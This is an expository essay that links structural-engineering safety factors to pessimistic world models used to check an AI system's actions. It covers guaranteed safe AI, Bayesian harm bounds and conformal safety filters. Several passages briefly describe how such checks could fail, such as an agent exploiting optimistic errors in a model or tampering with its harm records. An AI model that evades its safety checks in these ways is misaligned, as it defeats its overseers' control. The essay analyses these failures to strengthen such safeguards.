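This calculation is rough, because a few of Proske and Schmid's 21 studies do model human error and the two sets of data don't cover the same countries. The share of failures caused by errors is also hard to determine. Ren and colleagues complain that investigations usually stop once they identify a "design error" or "construction error". A collapse may need both a badly made connection and an unusually heavy snowfall, but an investigator who is looking for a mistake will blame the connection. Still, the share would have to be far lower than the surveys suggest for the discrepancy to disappear.

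The discrepancy arises partly because the calculations cover members reaching a limit state, while the records cover buildings that are beyond repair. If only one in three calculated failures led to a collapse, that would explain the whole ratio of 3.2 for buildings, but not a factor of 8 or more.

Unrecorded collapses could also lower the observed frequency. Collapses that kill nobody probably go unreported more often, especially where no authority keeps a register. Two out of three collapses would have to be missing from the records to bring the ratio for buildings down to 1. Underreporting on that scale seems unlikely for bridges in rich countries, where the data are much better and the ratio is still 1.7.

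The rest is presumably hidden strength from conservative formulas, load-bearing cladding and quality control. Proske calls this implicit safety and treats the ratio of calculated to observed failures as a measure of it. But gross errors add to the observed failures and lower the ratio, so it understates the reserve of a structure without such errors.

### Offshore platforms in hurricanes

Collapse statistics for buildings rarely record the load each structure faced. But for oil platforms in the Gulf of Mexico, engineers can reconstruct the waves at each site after a hurricane and compare what was predicted for each platform with what happened.

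Hurricane Andrew crossed the Gulf in August 1992. The industry blog Bud's Offshore Energy reports that about 700 platforms met hurricane-force winds and 241 had substantial damage. Engineers observed the performance of more than 3,000 platforms in all. *Development of pile foundation bias factors using observed behavior of platforms* reports that the pile foundations of several platforms did not fail, although analysis predicted they would.

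Engineers used these results to estimate a bias factor, which corrects the predicted safety margin to match what they observed. *Development of bias in analytical predictions based on behavior of platforms* describes the Bayesian updating they used. The first phase, which ended in October 1993, produced a single factor for the whole platform. Later phases produced separate factors for the jacket (the steel frame that stands on the seabed) and for sideways and vertical failure of the piles.

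As a simplified example of the method, suppose engineers think real platforms are equally likely to be as strong as predicted or 20 percent stronger. Three platforms, each with a predicted strength of 0.9 times the load, go through a storm. The ratio of strength to load has a lognormal scatter of 20 percent.

| | If predictions are accurate | If platforms are 20% stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one platform survives | 30% | 65% |
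| Chance that all three survive | 2.7% | 27% |

If all three survive, the probability that platforms are stronger than predicted rises from 50 to 91 percent. A platform with a predicted strength of twice the load would almost certainly survive in either case, so its survival is almost no evidence. Most of the 3,000 platforms probably provided little evidence, and the useful evidence came from the few that were close to failure.

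The example also assumes that the three platforms are independent. If the engineers overestimated the waves for the whole area, all three platforms would survive for the same reason, and their survival would wrongly suggest that they were strong.

Later hurricanes allowed engineers to repeat the test. The Minerals Management Service, then the US regulator, funded a study of Hurricane Lili that compared how several platforms performed with what the American Petroleum Institute's design standard would have predicted. A similar project for Hurricane Ivan collected damage reports into a database and compared them with calculated damage; it was published by BSEE, a successor agency. Energo Engineering's *Assessment of Fixed Offshore Platform Performance in Katrina and Rita* (2007) combined the bias factors from Andrew, Lili, Ivan, Katrina and Rita.

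According to the trade magazine Offshore, both collapse analysis and experience showed that the median platform fails at no less than twice its design load. About 40 percent of extra capacity comes from load moving to other members after one yields, which the safety factors and other known sources of conservatism don't account for. Modern analyses include this effect but still underestimate strength by 10 to 15 percent.

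The load estimates, by contrast, were too low. *Responses to hurricanes significant, diverse, widespread* (Ward, O'Conner et al., 2007) reports that hurricanes Ivan, Katrina and Rita exceeded the design conditions at many locations and destroyed both fixed and floating structures. Because platforms were also stronger than their designers calculated, the two errors would have partly cancelled out if engineers had counted only collapses, and the predictions would have looked more accurate than they were.

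### Why a larger factor stops few gross errors

A gross error can remove far more strength than a safety factor adds. The 6-metre beam from earlier sections has a β of 3.5, or a failure probability of 1 in 4,300. Suppose 1 in 1,000 such beams contains a serious mistake, such as the wrong steel section. The next table compares making every beam 20 percent stronger with adding a check that finds nine out of ten of these mistakes before the beam is used.

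| Effect of the mistake | Original beam | 20% stronger | Original beam with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 4,300 |
| Beam loses half its strength | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 3,200 |
| Beam loses 70% of its strength | 1 in 810 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 |

The extra strength makes failure about 70 times less likely when there are no mistakes, but only about 20 percent less likely when mistakes remove 70 percent of the strength, because a beam with such a mistake will almost certainly fail even with the extra strength. The check works about equally well for both kinds of mistake and needs no extra steel.

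Extra strength saves some of the beams that lose half their strength, and it would save more of those with smaller defects. But it can't change how often people make mistakes. Ren and colleagues quote the engineer D. E. Allen's judgment that safety factors are "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error".

### Inspected and uninspected brick walls

The bureau's 1980 figures for brick walls might suggest that a reliability index can include gross errors, because β was 7.4 for walls with inspected workmanship and 4.7 for walls without inspection. Under a normal distribution, these values correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 15 trillion and 1 in 770,000, so inspection appears to make a wall about 20 million times safer.

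Inspection cannot reduce real failures by as much as the β values of 7.4 with inspection and 4.7 without it imply. The two values reflect the variability of ordinary workmanship, such as uneven joints and slightly crooked walls, which the model includes in the distribution of strength. If the mean strength and the load were the same in both cases, a combined coefficient of variation 57 percent higher without inspection would lower β from 7.4 to 4.7 in the lognormal formula. When β is this high, a moderate change in variability changes the calculated probability of failure enormously.

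Inspection reduces failures from gross errors in proportion to the share of errors it finds. If 1 wall in 10,000 has a mistake that will bring it down, and inspectors find 90 percent of these mistakes, the failure probability falls to about 1 in 100,000. That is a worthwhile improvement, but it is still far above 1 in 15 trillion, and reducing ordinary variability would not lower it further.

Bakeer and Jäger (2025), in *Quality Control and Structural Reliability*, treat quality control as a filter that rejects poor batches and so reduces the variability of those that remain. In their approximation, the partial factor on strength is proportional to e^(1.4V), where V is the coefficient of variation. For a concrete-block wall, they found that quality control could reduce V by 0.06, which lowers the factor from 1.5 to about 1.38 and saves about 8 percent of the material. Nearly all the benefit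 came from controlling the strength of the blocks and the quality of the bricklaying, while testing the mortar made little difference.

A builder who applies the lower factor uses this benefit to make the walls thinner, so the notional reliability stays the same. If the inspectors then become careless, the walls will have both more variation and less margin.

### Checking, redundancy and new rules

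The most direct defence against gross errors is checking. Ren and colleagues describe a model by Kupfer and Rackwitz in which the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with checking time. If the first day of checking finds half the errors in a design, the second day finds another quarter and the third an eighth. The model can help engineers decide how to divide limited checking time, since a day spent on an unchecked design should find more errors than a fourth day on one already checked for three.

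It also assumes that a checker will find any error if given enough time. But a checker who shares the designer's misunderstanding can miss the error no matter how long they spend on the calculation. A second engineer who starts again from the drawings is more likely to find it.

Ren and colleagues want the industry to look at the conditions that lead to mistakes, such as poor project planning or a budget too small for proper checking. They argue that blaming individuals gets in the way of learning from failures. In *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety*, Ren (2024) surveyed the Dutch construction sector to identify the most important conditions and asked experts to estimate how much each one changes the probability of an error. Ren then used the estimates in a reliability calculation for a structure. The calculated probability therefore includes human error, but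 the inputs are expert judgments, which a code committee would find harder to defend than tests on steel.

Redundancy limits the damage from undetected mistakes. Suppose four of the 6-metre beams share a load, as in the previous section, and one has no strength because of a mistake. The other three have a combined mean strength of 240 kilonewton-metres against a mean load effect of 180, which gives a β of 2.2 and a 1 in 66 probability of collapse. A single beam with the same mistake would be certain to fail.

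But if the mistake is in the drawing for all four beams and leaves each with only half its intended strength, the group has a 79 percent chance of collapse. Redundancy therefore does very little to protect against a wrong assumption used throughout the design, although it does protect against local mistakes.

Such wrong assumptions may persist until a collapse exposes them and committees change the rules. Proske gives several examples. French engineers built more than 200 cable bridges within a few years of 1830, but the enthusiasm ended in 1850 when the Basse-Chaîne bridge collapsed and killed over 200 people. Several steel box-girder bridges collapsed around 1970 after a similar wave of enthusiasm. More recently, the Norwegian authorities closed 14 timber bridges as a precaution after one at Tretten collapsed.

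Engineers also correct the design loads. After floods on the Elbe in 2002, 2006, 2011 and 2013, they proposed raising the river's design flood from 4,000 to 4,545 cubic metres per second. Swiss engineers have designed buildings for earthquakes since 1970, but only the rules in force since 2003 are adequate by today's standards.

A better code improves safety slowly because new rules mostly apply to new structures. Owners can generally keep using a structure that was legal when it was built. Only about 15 percent of Switzerland's 2.5 million structures meet the current earthquake requirements, and Proske estimates that strengthening the rest would cost tens to hundreds of billions of euros. In Proske's data, the collapse frequency of bridges appears to fall by a factor of about 5 per century, partly because of better maintenance. Ignorance of how structures behave caused more than half of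 bridge collapses before 1900 and causes almost none today, but Proske expects new materials and digital design tools to introduce hazards that engineers will again underestimate at first.

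## Pessimism in a world model used to check safety

Some AI researchers want to check an AI system's actions before it takes them, much as engineers check a beam's design before construction. A computer would use a world model to predict the effects of each proposed action and estimate the probability of harm, then block the action if that probability is too high. To allow for wrong predictions, developers can make the world model pessimistic, so that it overstates the probability of harm.

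### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such proposals, which they call guaranteed safe AI. Each one has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example by limiting the probability that someone gets hurt.
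- The verifier proves or calculates how well the AI system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

One of their examples is screening orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen. The system accepts a sequence only if its risk is below a conservative limit. In designs like this, the AI can remain a black box because the verifier only has to check its outputs.

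Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without anyone intervening, they infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. (The inference is also weaker than it sounds, since a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 percent chance of covering a million without a failure.)

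They also write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before better theory cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. This probably gives theory too much credit. Proske's collapse data show a slower decline, partly due to better maintenance.

Their definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overapproximate those effects conservatively. The model should therefore allow more outcomes than the real world will produce, so that if all of them are acceptable, the real one is too. If the model leaves out something that can happen, the verifier may produce a proof that is valid for the model but doesn't cover that outcome.

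People are the clearest case because nobody can predict them accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier check the specification against all of them. A model of a pedestrian might include stopping, walking on and running into the road, with no estimate of how likely each one is. This handles what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can put a probability on the outcomes. Formally, the model gives a set of probability distributions for each state and action instead of just one.

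The most pessimistic approach uses no world model at all and requires the system to meet its specification in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues put this at the top of their scale for ranking world models. It might work for a simple property of a computer program, but hardly any useful physical action is safe in every imaginable world.

Even with a perfect proof, a plan can be unsafe if the model is wrong. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a figure the proof does not provide. A plan proved safe for n steps is then safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million but only 37 percent if ε is one in 1,000.

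### What too little and too much pessimism cost

Optimistic errors in a world model are more dangerous when an AI system uses the model to search for good actions. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

Suppose a system considers 1,000 actions, each with a true 1 in 100 chance of causing harm. The world model estimates that chance correctly for 990 of them but estimates it at 1 in a million for the other 10. A verifier that accepts any action with an estimated chance of harm below 1 in 10,000 will accept only those 10. The model is therefore wrong about every action the system is allowed to take, even though it is right about 99 percent of the actions considered. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that predictive accuracy alone can't show that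 a world model is safe to use.

Too much pessimism blocks useful actions and gives developers a reason to drop the check. Dalrymple and colleagues expect burdensome safety measures to create an incentive to disregard them. Refusing to act also isn't always safe. A self-driving car can't safely switch off its controller on a motorway, so Dalrymple and colleagues want such systems to have a trustworthy backup that can bring them to a safe state.

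### Four ways to make a check stricter

Suppose a world model contains two theories about the effects of a proposed action. The benign theory has a weight of 0.97, meaning that it has a 97 percent probability of being correct given the data so far. Under this theory, the action causes harm one time in a million. The dangerous theory has a weight of 0.03, and under it the probability of harm is 0.02. The weighted average is

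0.97 × 0.000001 + 0.03 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0006

or about 6 in 10,000. Nearly all of it comes from the dangerous theory. If the acceptance limit is 1 in 1,000, the action passes.

A builder who wants more caution can adjust four things:

- **The range of a parameter.** The figure of 0.02 might depend on a quantity that nobody has measured well, such as how quickly a person reacts. If plausible values put the probability of harm anywhere up to 0.04, using the top of the range doubles the average to 0.0012.
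- **The set of theories in a worst case.** The builder can ignore the average and use the highest probability of harm under any theory that counts. This is 0.02 if the dangerous theory counts and one in a million if it doesn't.
- **The weight on harmful theories.** Multiplying the dangerous theory's weight by 10, then rescaling both weights so that they add up to 1, raises it from 0.03 to 0.24. The average becomes 0.0047.
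- **The acceptance limit.** The builder can leave the estimate alone and lower the limit to 1 in 10,000.

The table shows the results of applying these rules to the same action and to a second action, whose probability of harm is 0.0005 under both theories. The limit is 1 in 1,000 in every row except the last.

| Rule | Action on which the theories disagree | Action on which they agree |
|---|---|---|
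| Average | 0.0006, accept | 0.0005, accept |
| Average with the parameter at the top of its range | 0.0012, reject | 0.0005, accept |
| Worst case, both theories | 0.02, reject | 0.0005, accept |
| Worst case, benign theory only | 0.000001, accept | 0.0005, accept |
| Average with extra weight on the dangerous theory | 0.0047, reject | 0.0005, accept |
| Average with a limit of 1 in 10,000 | 0.0006, reject | 0.0005, reject |

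The lower limit blocks both actions, while the parameter range, the extra weight and the worst case over both theories block only the action whose effects are in doubt. Separate load factors have the same advantage over a single safety factor because they can add more margin for the less certain loads.

The acceptance limit therefore corresponds to a design code's target reliability. It sets the tolerable risk, regardless of what anyone knows about a particular action. Dalrymple and colleagues say the specification should encode society's risk criteria, ideally chosen through collective deliberation.

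The parameter range is the most similar to a load factor, because it replaces an uncertain quantity with an unfavourable value. Giving extra weight to harmful theories has a similar effect, but it changes the probability of a theory rather than the quantities within it.

Choosing the set of theories is more like choosing between a normal and a Gumbel distribution for a load than like setting any of a code's factors. Code committees choose the distribution before they compute any factors. In the two-theory example, the choice of theories changes the answer by a factor of 20,000.

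Builders who adjust several of these at once can lose track of the total margin. Using the top of the parameter range, the tenfold weight and the lower limit together would raise the ratio of estimated harm to the limit from 0.6 to 94, making the check nearly 160 times as strict.

### Bounding harm when the true theory is unknown

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out when the worst case over theories gives a valid upper bound on harm. They start with several theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. Most of the theories could be wrong about the harm, but the highest estimate from any of them must be at least as high as the correct one. In practice, some theories are more plausible than others, so the method needs a threshold for how implausible a theory must be before it can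 be ignored.

In their notation, a theory τ assigns a probability to every possible set of observations. Its prior P(τ) is its weight before any data arrive. Its posterior P(τ | D), its weight after the data D, is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of D under τ. The context x is the situation together with the proposed action, and H = 1 means that harm occurs. The aim is to bound P(H = 1 | x, τ*), the probability of harm under the true theory τ*, without knowing which theory is true.

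The easier case is independent data, where each observation comes from the same fixed distribution and doesn't depend on the others. With enough data, the true theory gets the largest weight. Bengio and colleagues then pick a cautious theory τ̃, the one with the largest product of weight and probability of harm, and show that

P(H = 1 | x, τ*) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃)

The cautious theory's weight multiplied by its probability of harm is at least as large as the same product for the true theory. Since the cautious theory's weight is no larger than the true theory's, its probability of harm must be at least as large.

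In the example, the products are about 0.000001 for the benign theory and 0.0006 for the dangerous one, so the bound is 0.02. The dangerous theory would keep setting the bound until its weight fell below about 1 in 20,000.

This result guarantees that some amount of data is enough but doesn't give the amount. With less data, the bound can fail. Suppose the true theory gives harm a probability of 0.02 but has a weight of only 0.001 so far, while a false theory with a weight of 0.999 gives harm a probability of 0.001. The false theory has the larger product of weight and harm probability, so the upper bound is 0.001, a twentieth of the true probability.

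### Data from an agent's own choices

An agent's actions depend partly on what it has already seen, so its data are not independent, and the true theory may never get the largest weight. Bengio and colleagues use a weaker guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior. If the prior is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the weight has at least a 95 percent chance of always staying at or above 0.005.

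The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's weight, which doesn't rise on average as data arrive. A positive quantity with this property has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value.

One bound follows directly. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

P(H = 1 | x, τ*) ≤ max P(τ | D) P(H = 1 | x, τ) / (δP(τ*))

where the maximum is over all the theories. In the example, this is 0.0006/0.005 = 0.12. If the true theory's prior were 0.01, the bound would be 1.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

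The better bound uses a parameter α to decide which theories count. Rank the theories by weight, and admit a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any admitted theory. It holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided that

α < δP(τ*)

The dangerous theory has 0.03 of the combined weight, so it is in the set if α is 0.03 or less. With a prior of 0.1 and δ of 0.05, α must be below 0.005, so the theory is included and the bound is 0.02, a sixth of the weaker bound. A builder who chose an α of 0.031 would exclude the dangerous theory and get a bound of one in a million.

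More data could show which theory is right, but collecting them may be dangerous. With α just below 0.005, the system would have to try the action about 90 times without harm before it could exclude the dangerous theory. If the dangerous theory is true, there is an 84 percent chance of harm during those trials. The evidence therefore has to come from observations that distinguish the theories without risking the harm.

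The acceptance limit, a probability that applies while the bound is valid, is easy to confuse with δ, the probability that the bound fails. The minimum material strengths that aircraft engineers use come with a similar pair of numbers.

For a single accepted action, the total probability of harm can be as high as the limit plus δ. With δ at 5 percent, lowering the limit from one in 1,000 to one in a million barely changes this maximum. To guarantee a total of at most two in a million, a builder could set both the limit and δ at one in a million. With a prior of 0.1 on the true theory, α would then have to be below one in 10 million, so some very implausible theories would help set the bound.

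### What the guarantee assumes about the prior

Every one of these bounds requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues use a fair coin to show what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose the only theories on the list are that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and that it lands heads 40 percent of the time. After 1,000 tosses, a surplus of 32 heads or tails is typical and gives odds of more than 400,000 to 1 in favour of one of the theories. With more tosses, the odds swing between the two indefinitely. The data can therefore make the system almost certain of a false theory, and no value of α admits a theory that isn't on the list.

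Adding more theories makes it more likely that the list includes the true one but leaves less prior weight for each. With a million equally likely theories and δ at 0.05, α must be below 1 in 20 million. The worst case then covers many more theories, and some may wrongly predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among six open problems. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

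Another problem is computing the weights, since the number of theories is usually enormous. Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to approximate the weights, which introduces errors. An agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

The system also depends on accurate records of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about actual harm with one about recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both make the same predictions, so the data fit both equally well. A small enough α will probably keep both in the set. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harm, the check can then block the first attempt to tamper.

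### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a small simulated game. An agent has 10 actions, each described by a random string of ten zeros and ones. An action's average reward is the number of places where its string and a hidden string of the same length both have a one. Individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1.

If a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the game. The threshold is the expected average reward of the best action, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. An action whose average reward equals the threshold causes an explosion half the time. If there is no explosion, the game ends after 25 actions or when the check rejects all 10 possible actions.

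There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden strings, each of which is a theory with the same prior. The agent updates their weights after every reward. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games with each version of the check, using several acceptance limits:

| Basis of the check | Result |
|---|---|
| True theory, which a real system would not know | Almost no explosions at low limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
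| Average over theories | No explosions at low limits, frequent ones at higher limits, and generally less reward than with the true theory |
| Worst case with α near 0 | Few explosions, but almost every action rejected and little reward |
| Worst case with α near 1 | Few actions rejected and frequent explosions |
| Worst case with α in between | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
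| Cautious theory from the independent-data bound | Similar to a low α |

Even with the true theory, a limit of 0.1 did not prevent explosions, because the limit applies to each action separately. An agent that takes 25 actions with a 10 percent risk each has a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion. An acceptance limit means little unless it specifies a period or a number of actions, just as a reliability target must be specified as annual or 50-year.

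A separate test let the agent act at random and compared the estimated probability of harm with the true probability. With a prior of 1/1,024, the bound is guaranteed to hold at least 1 − 1,024α of the time. This guarantee is meaningless once α exceeds about 0.001, and a 95 percent guarantee requires an α below 0.00005. In practice, the bound held far more often than guaranteed at larger values of α.

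That success rate is misleading, however, because it came from less dangerous actions, where an error matters less. For actions with a true probability of harm of 0.5, a large α usually produced an underestimate.

The game shows the downside of caution under favourable conditions. The true theory was always on the list, and 1,024 theories are few enough for a computer to consider every one. Neither condition would hold for a model of a hospital or a power grid.

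### Research in 2025 and 2026

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists quantitative guarantees as a research aim but concludes that current methods can't give strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave. The largest public attempt to develop better methods has since moved towards problems that need simpler world models.

That attempt is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In a call for proposals, ARIA (2025) said the programme aimed to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that would identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Nine teams began work on applications. One project aims to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded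 ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). Grid operators had not adopted the project's learning method because it lacked safety guarantees.

In November 2025, the agency cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he probably would not have funded any team for the next phase. Frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the needed abilities.

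ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids, though the existing ones continued. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, this round was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface. Rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and it now starts its applications with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

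A world model needs less pessimism for checking software than for checking a power grid. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of translating code between programming languages, the world model consists only of the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Its builder can still misjudge the attacker, but doesn't have to predict how millions of people will use their heat pumps, as the builder of a grid model does.

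The programme has kept some of its work on uncertain models. Its modelling language is meant to handle both probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, and a specification could limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Ammann also wants methods for affected groups to deliberate over how much risk is acceptable, which would set that limit separately from the model.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent should learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier research in which the error from this kind of simplification was measurable. Builders could use the measured error to decide how far to widen a model's ranges, much as code committees use the scatter in test results. But error measured in familiar situations may understate the error in new ones,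 which an agent that learns and adapts will keep meeting.

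## Setting a model's margin from data and a target probability

Statisticians and control engineers have several methods for calculating a margin from a chosen error probability. These methods could set a world model's pessimism without the list of theories that the Bayesian bounds on harm require. They instead require data and an assumption that connects those data to future cases.

### Conformal prediction

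Conformal prediction puts a margin around a model's prediction, using the model's past errors to decide how wide it should be. An engineer chooses an acceptable probability of a miss, ε, and measures the model's error in n cases kept out of its training data. The margin is the kth smallest of these errors, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The error in the next case then stays within the margin with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

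This guarantee assumes that the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent cases from one unchanging source are exchangeable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 errors, so it has at least a k/(n + 1) chance of being no larger than the margin. As *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) notes, the guarantee holds for any predictor and any distribution of the motion it predicts. A bad model gets a larger margin, and its user doesn't have to choose between a normal and a Gumbel tail, as structural engineers do for loads.

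Suppose a neural network predicts a drone's path from its planned controls. Engineers fly 100 routes, chosen in the same way as future ones, and record the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions on each flight. The distances in the table are invented.

| Acceptable probability of a miss | k | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81 | 0.42 m |
| 10% | 91 | 0.58 m |
| 5% | 96 | 0.75 m |
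| 1% | 100 | 1.10 m |
| 0.1% | 101 | None, because there are only 100 errors |

With ε at 10 percent, a planner would keep the predicted path at least 2.58 metres from the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 2 metres. The drone could fly through a gap 2 metres wide, because it needs 0.58 metres on each side. With ε at 1 percent, it would need 2.2 metres, so it would have to go around. To set ε at 0.1 percent, the engineers would need at least 999 flights, since n must be at least 1/ε − 1.

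The example uses the largest error on each flight, so the margin covers the whole path. Engineers can also set a separate margin for each time step, but each guarantee then covers only that step. To keep the chance of any miss in 20 steps below 10 percent, they can allow a 0.5 percent chance of a miss at each step, which requires at least 199 flights and gives larger margins.

The 90 percent guarantee is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, including the test flights. If the 100 flights were unusually smooth, the margin would be too small for later ones. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter version that subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/2n) from ε before finding the margin. The margin is then large enough with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε at 10 percent, δ at 5 percent and 1,000 flights,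 the engineers would use the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st. With 100 flights, the amount to subtract is 0.12, which is more than ε itself, so the method gives no margin.

### Refusing unsafe actions

The same calculation can set the threshold for a safety filter, which gives each proposed action a danger score and refuses those that score too high. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) sets the threshold from the scores of actions known to be unsafe, so that the filter accepts a new unsafe action with a probability of at most ε. A target of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 recorded unsafe actions. A developer can collect that many in a simulator, but it would be hard to do so on a public road.

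This guarantee holds even for a filter that barely distinguishes safe actions from unsafe ones, because such a filter will reject almost everything. Mootz and colleagues measure how much of this overcaution comes from the world model. The model compresses each camera image into a set of numbers (a latent) and may give a safe situation and an unsafe one nearly the same latent. Wang and colleagues similarly note that a model can keep all the information it needs to predict rewards but lose a fact that separates safe actions from unsafe ones.

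Mootz and colleagues divide the latents and actions into cells and count the safe cases that share a cell with an unsafe one. If 150 of 1,000 safe cases do, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 15 percent of safe cases to catch every recorded unsafe one. They compared three designs with the same guaranteed miss rate in a visual navigation task. A separate encoder trained only to recognise safety refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

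### Designing for sampled cases

In chance-constrained optimisation, engineers look for the cheapest design or plan whose probability of breaking a constraint is at most ε. Traditional robust control instead requires the constraint to hold under every condition the engineer considers possible. Chance-constrained problems are usually too hard to solve exactly, so engineers often use the scenario approach, in which they sample N scenarios and find the cheapest design that satisfies the constraint in all of them.

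For a beam, this could mean sampling 3,000 values of the heaviest load in a year and making the beam strong enough for the largest. That largest load is what *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) calls a support constraint, because removing it would allow a cheaper design. A design with d adjustable quantities has at most d support constraints, and the probability that its true risk exceeds ε is at most

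Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from N. The engineer picks an N large enough to bring this sum below δ. The table shows the results for an ε of 1 in 1,000.

| Adjustable quantities | Confidence (1 − δ) | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 99.9999% | 13,800 |
| 10 | 95% | 15,700 |
| 100 | 95% | 117,000 |

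*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) points out that extra confidence requires few additional samples, because the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Dividing ε by 10, however, takes about 10 times as many samples.

The theorem applies to any distribution, but it requires independent samples and a convex constraint, according to *Inner approximations of stochastic programs for data-driven stochastic barrier function design* (2023). Convexity means that any weighted average of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Steering around an obstacle violates this because the paths to its left and right are both acceptable, but their average hits the obstacle.

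*Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024) proposes a method that needs far fewer samples when the target probability ε is small. The method scales the constraint and makes a mild assumption about the probability distribution, so the number of samples rises with a smaller power of 1/ε. If that power were one half, a target of 1 in a million would take thousands of samples instead of millions. The saving depends on the assumption holding for rare cases that the samples don't include.

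Samples from a simulator are cheap, but the guarantee then covers only the conditions that the simulator includes.

### Guarding against a range of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation accounts for the chance that the samples misrepresent the true distribution. The engineer starts with the distribution in which each of the n observed cases is equally likely, considers every distribution within a radius ρ of it, and picks the decision whose worst expected loss across these distributions is lowest.

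The usual measure of distance between distributions is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. Raising every observed load by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1, and so does raising 1 in 100 of them by 10. The set therefore includes distributions with rare extreme loads that nobody has observed.

*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) shows how to choose the radius so that it contains the true distribution with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With enough data, the radius is

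ρ = (ln(c₁/δ) / (c₂n))^(1/max(m, 2))

where m is the number of uncertain quantities, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on m and the tails of the distribution. The true expected loss is then no higher than the calculated worst case, with the same probability. If the loss changes by at most 2 for each unit of change in the uncertain quantity, the worst case is at most 2ρ above the observed average.

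The formula requires independent samples from a distribution with light tails. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) states the light-tail condition as a finite average of exp(‖x‖ᵃ) for some a above 1, where x is the uncertain quantity. A normal distribution satisfies this condition, but the formula does not cover lognormal or Gumbel distributions, which an engineer might also choose for a structural load, because they do not satisfy it.

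The radius also shrinks slowly when many quantities are uncertain. Halving it takes 4 times as much data for two quantities and 1,024 times as much for ten. *Distributionally Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Stochastic LTI Systems* (2026) says the radius in its guarantee may be overly conservative in practice. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), the bound on the loss can often hold with a smaller radius, even one too small to contain the true distribution with the chosen confidence.

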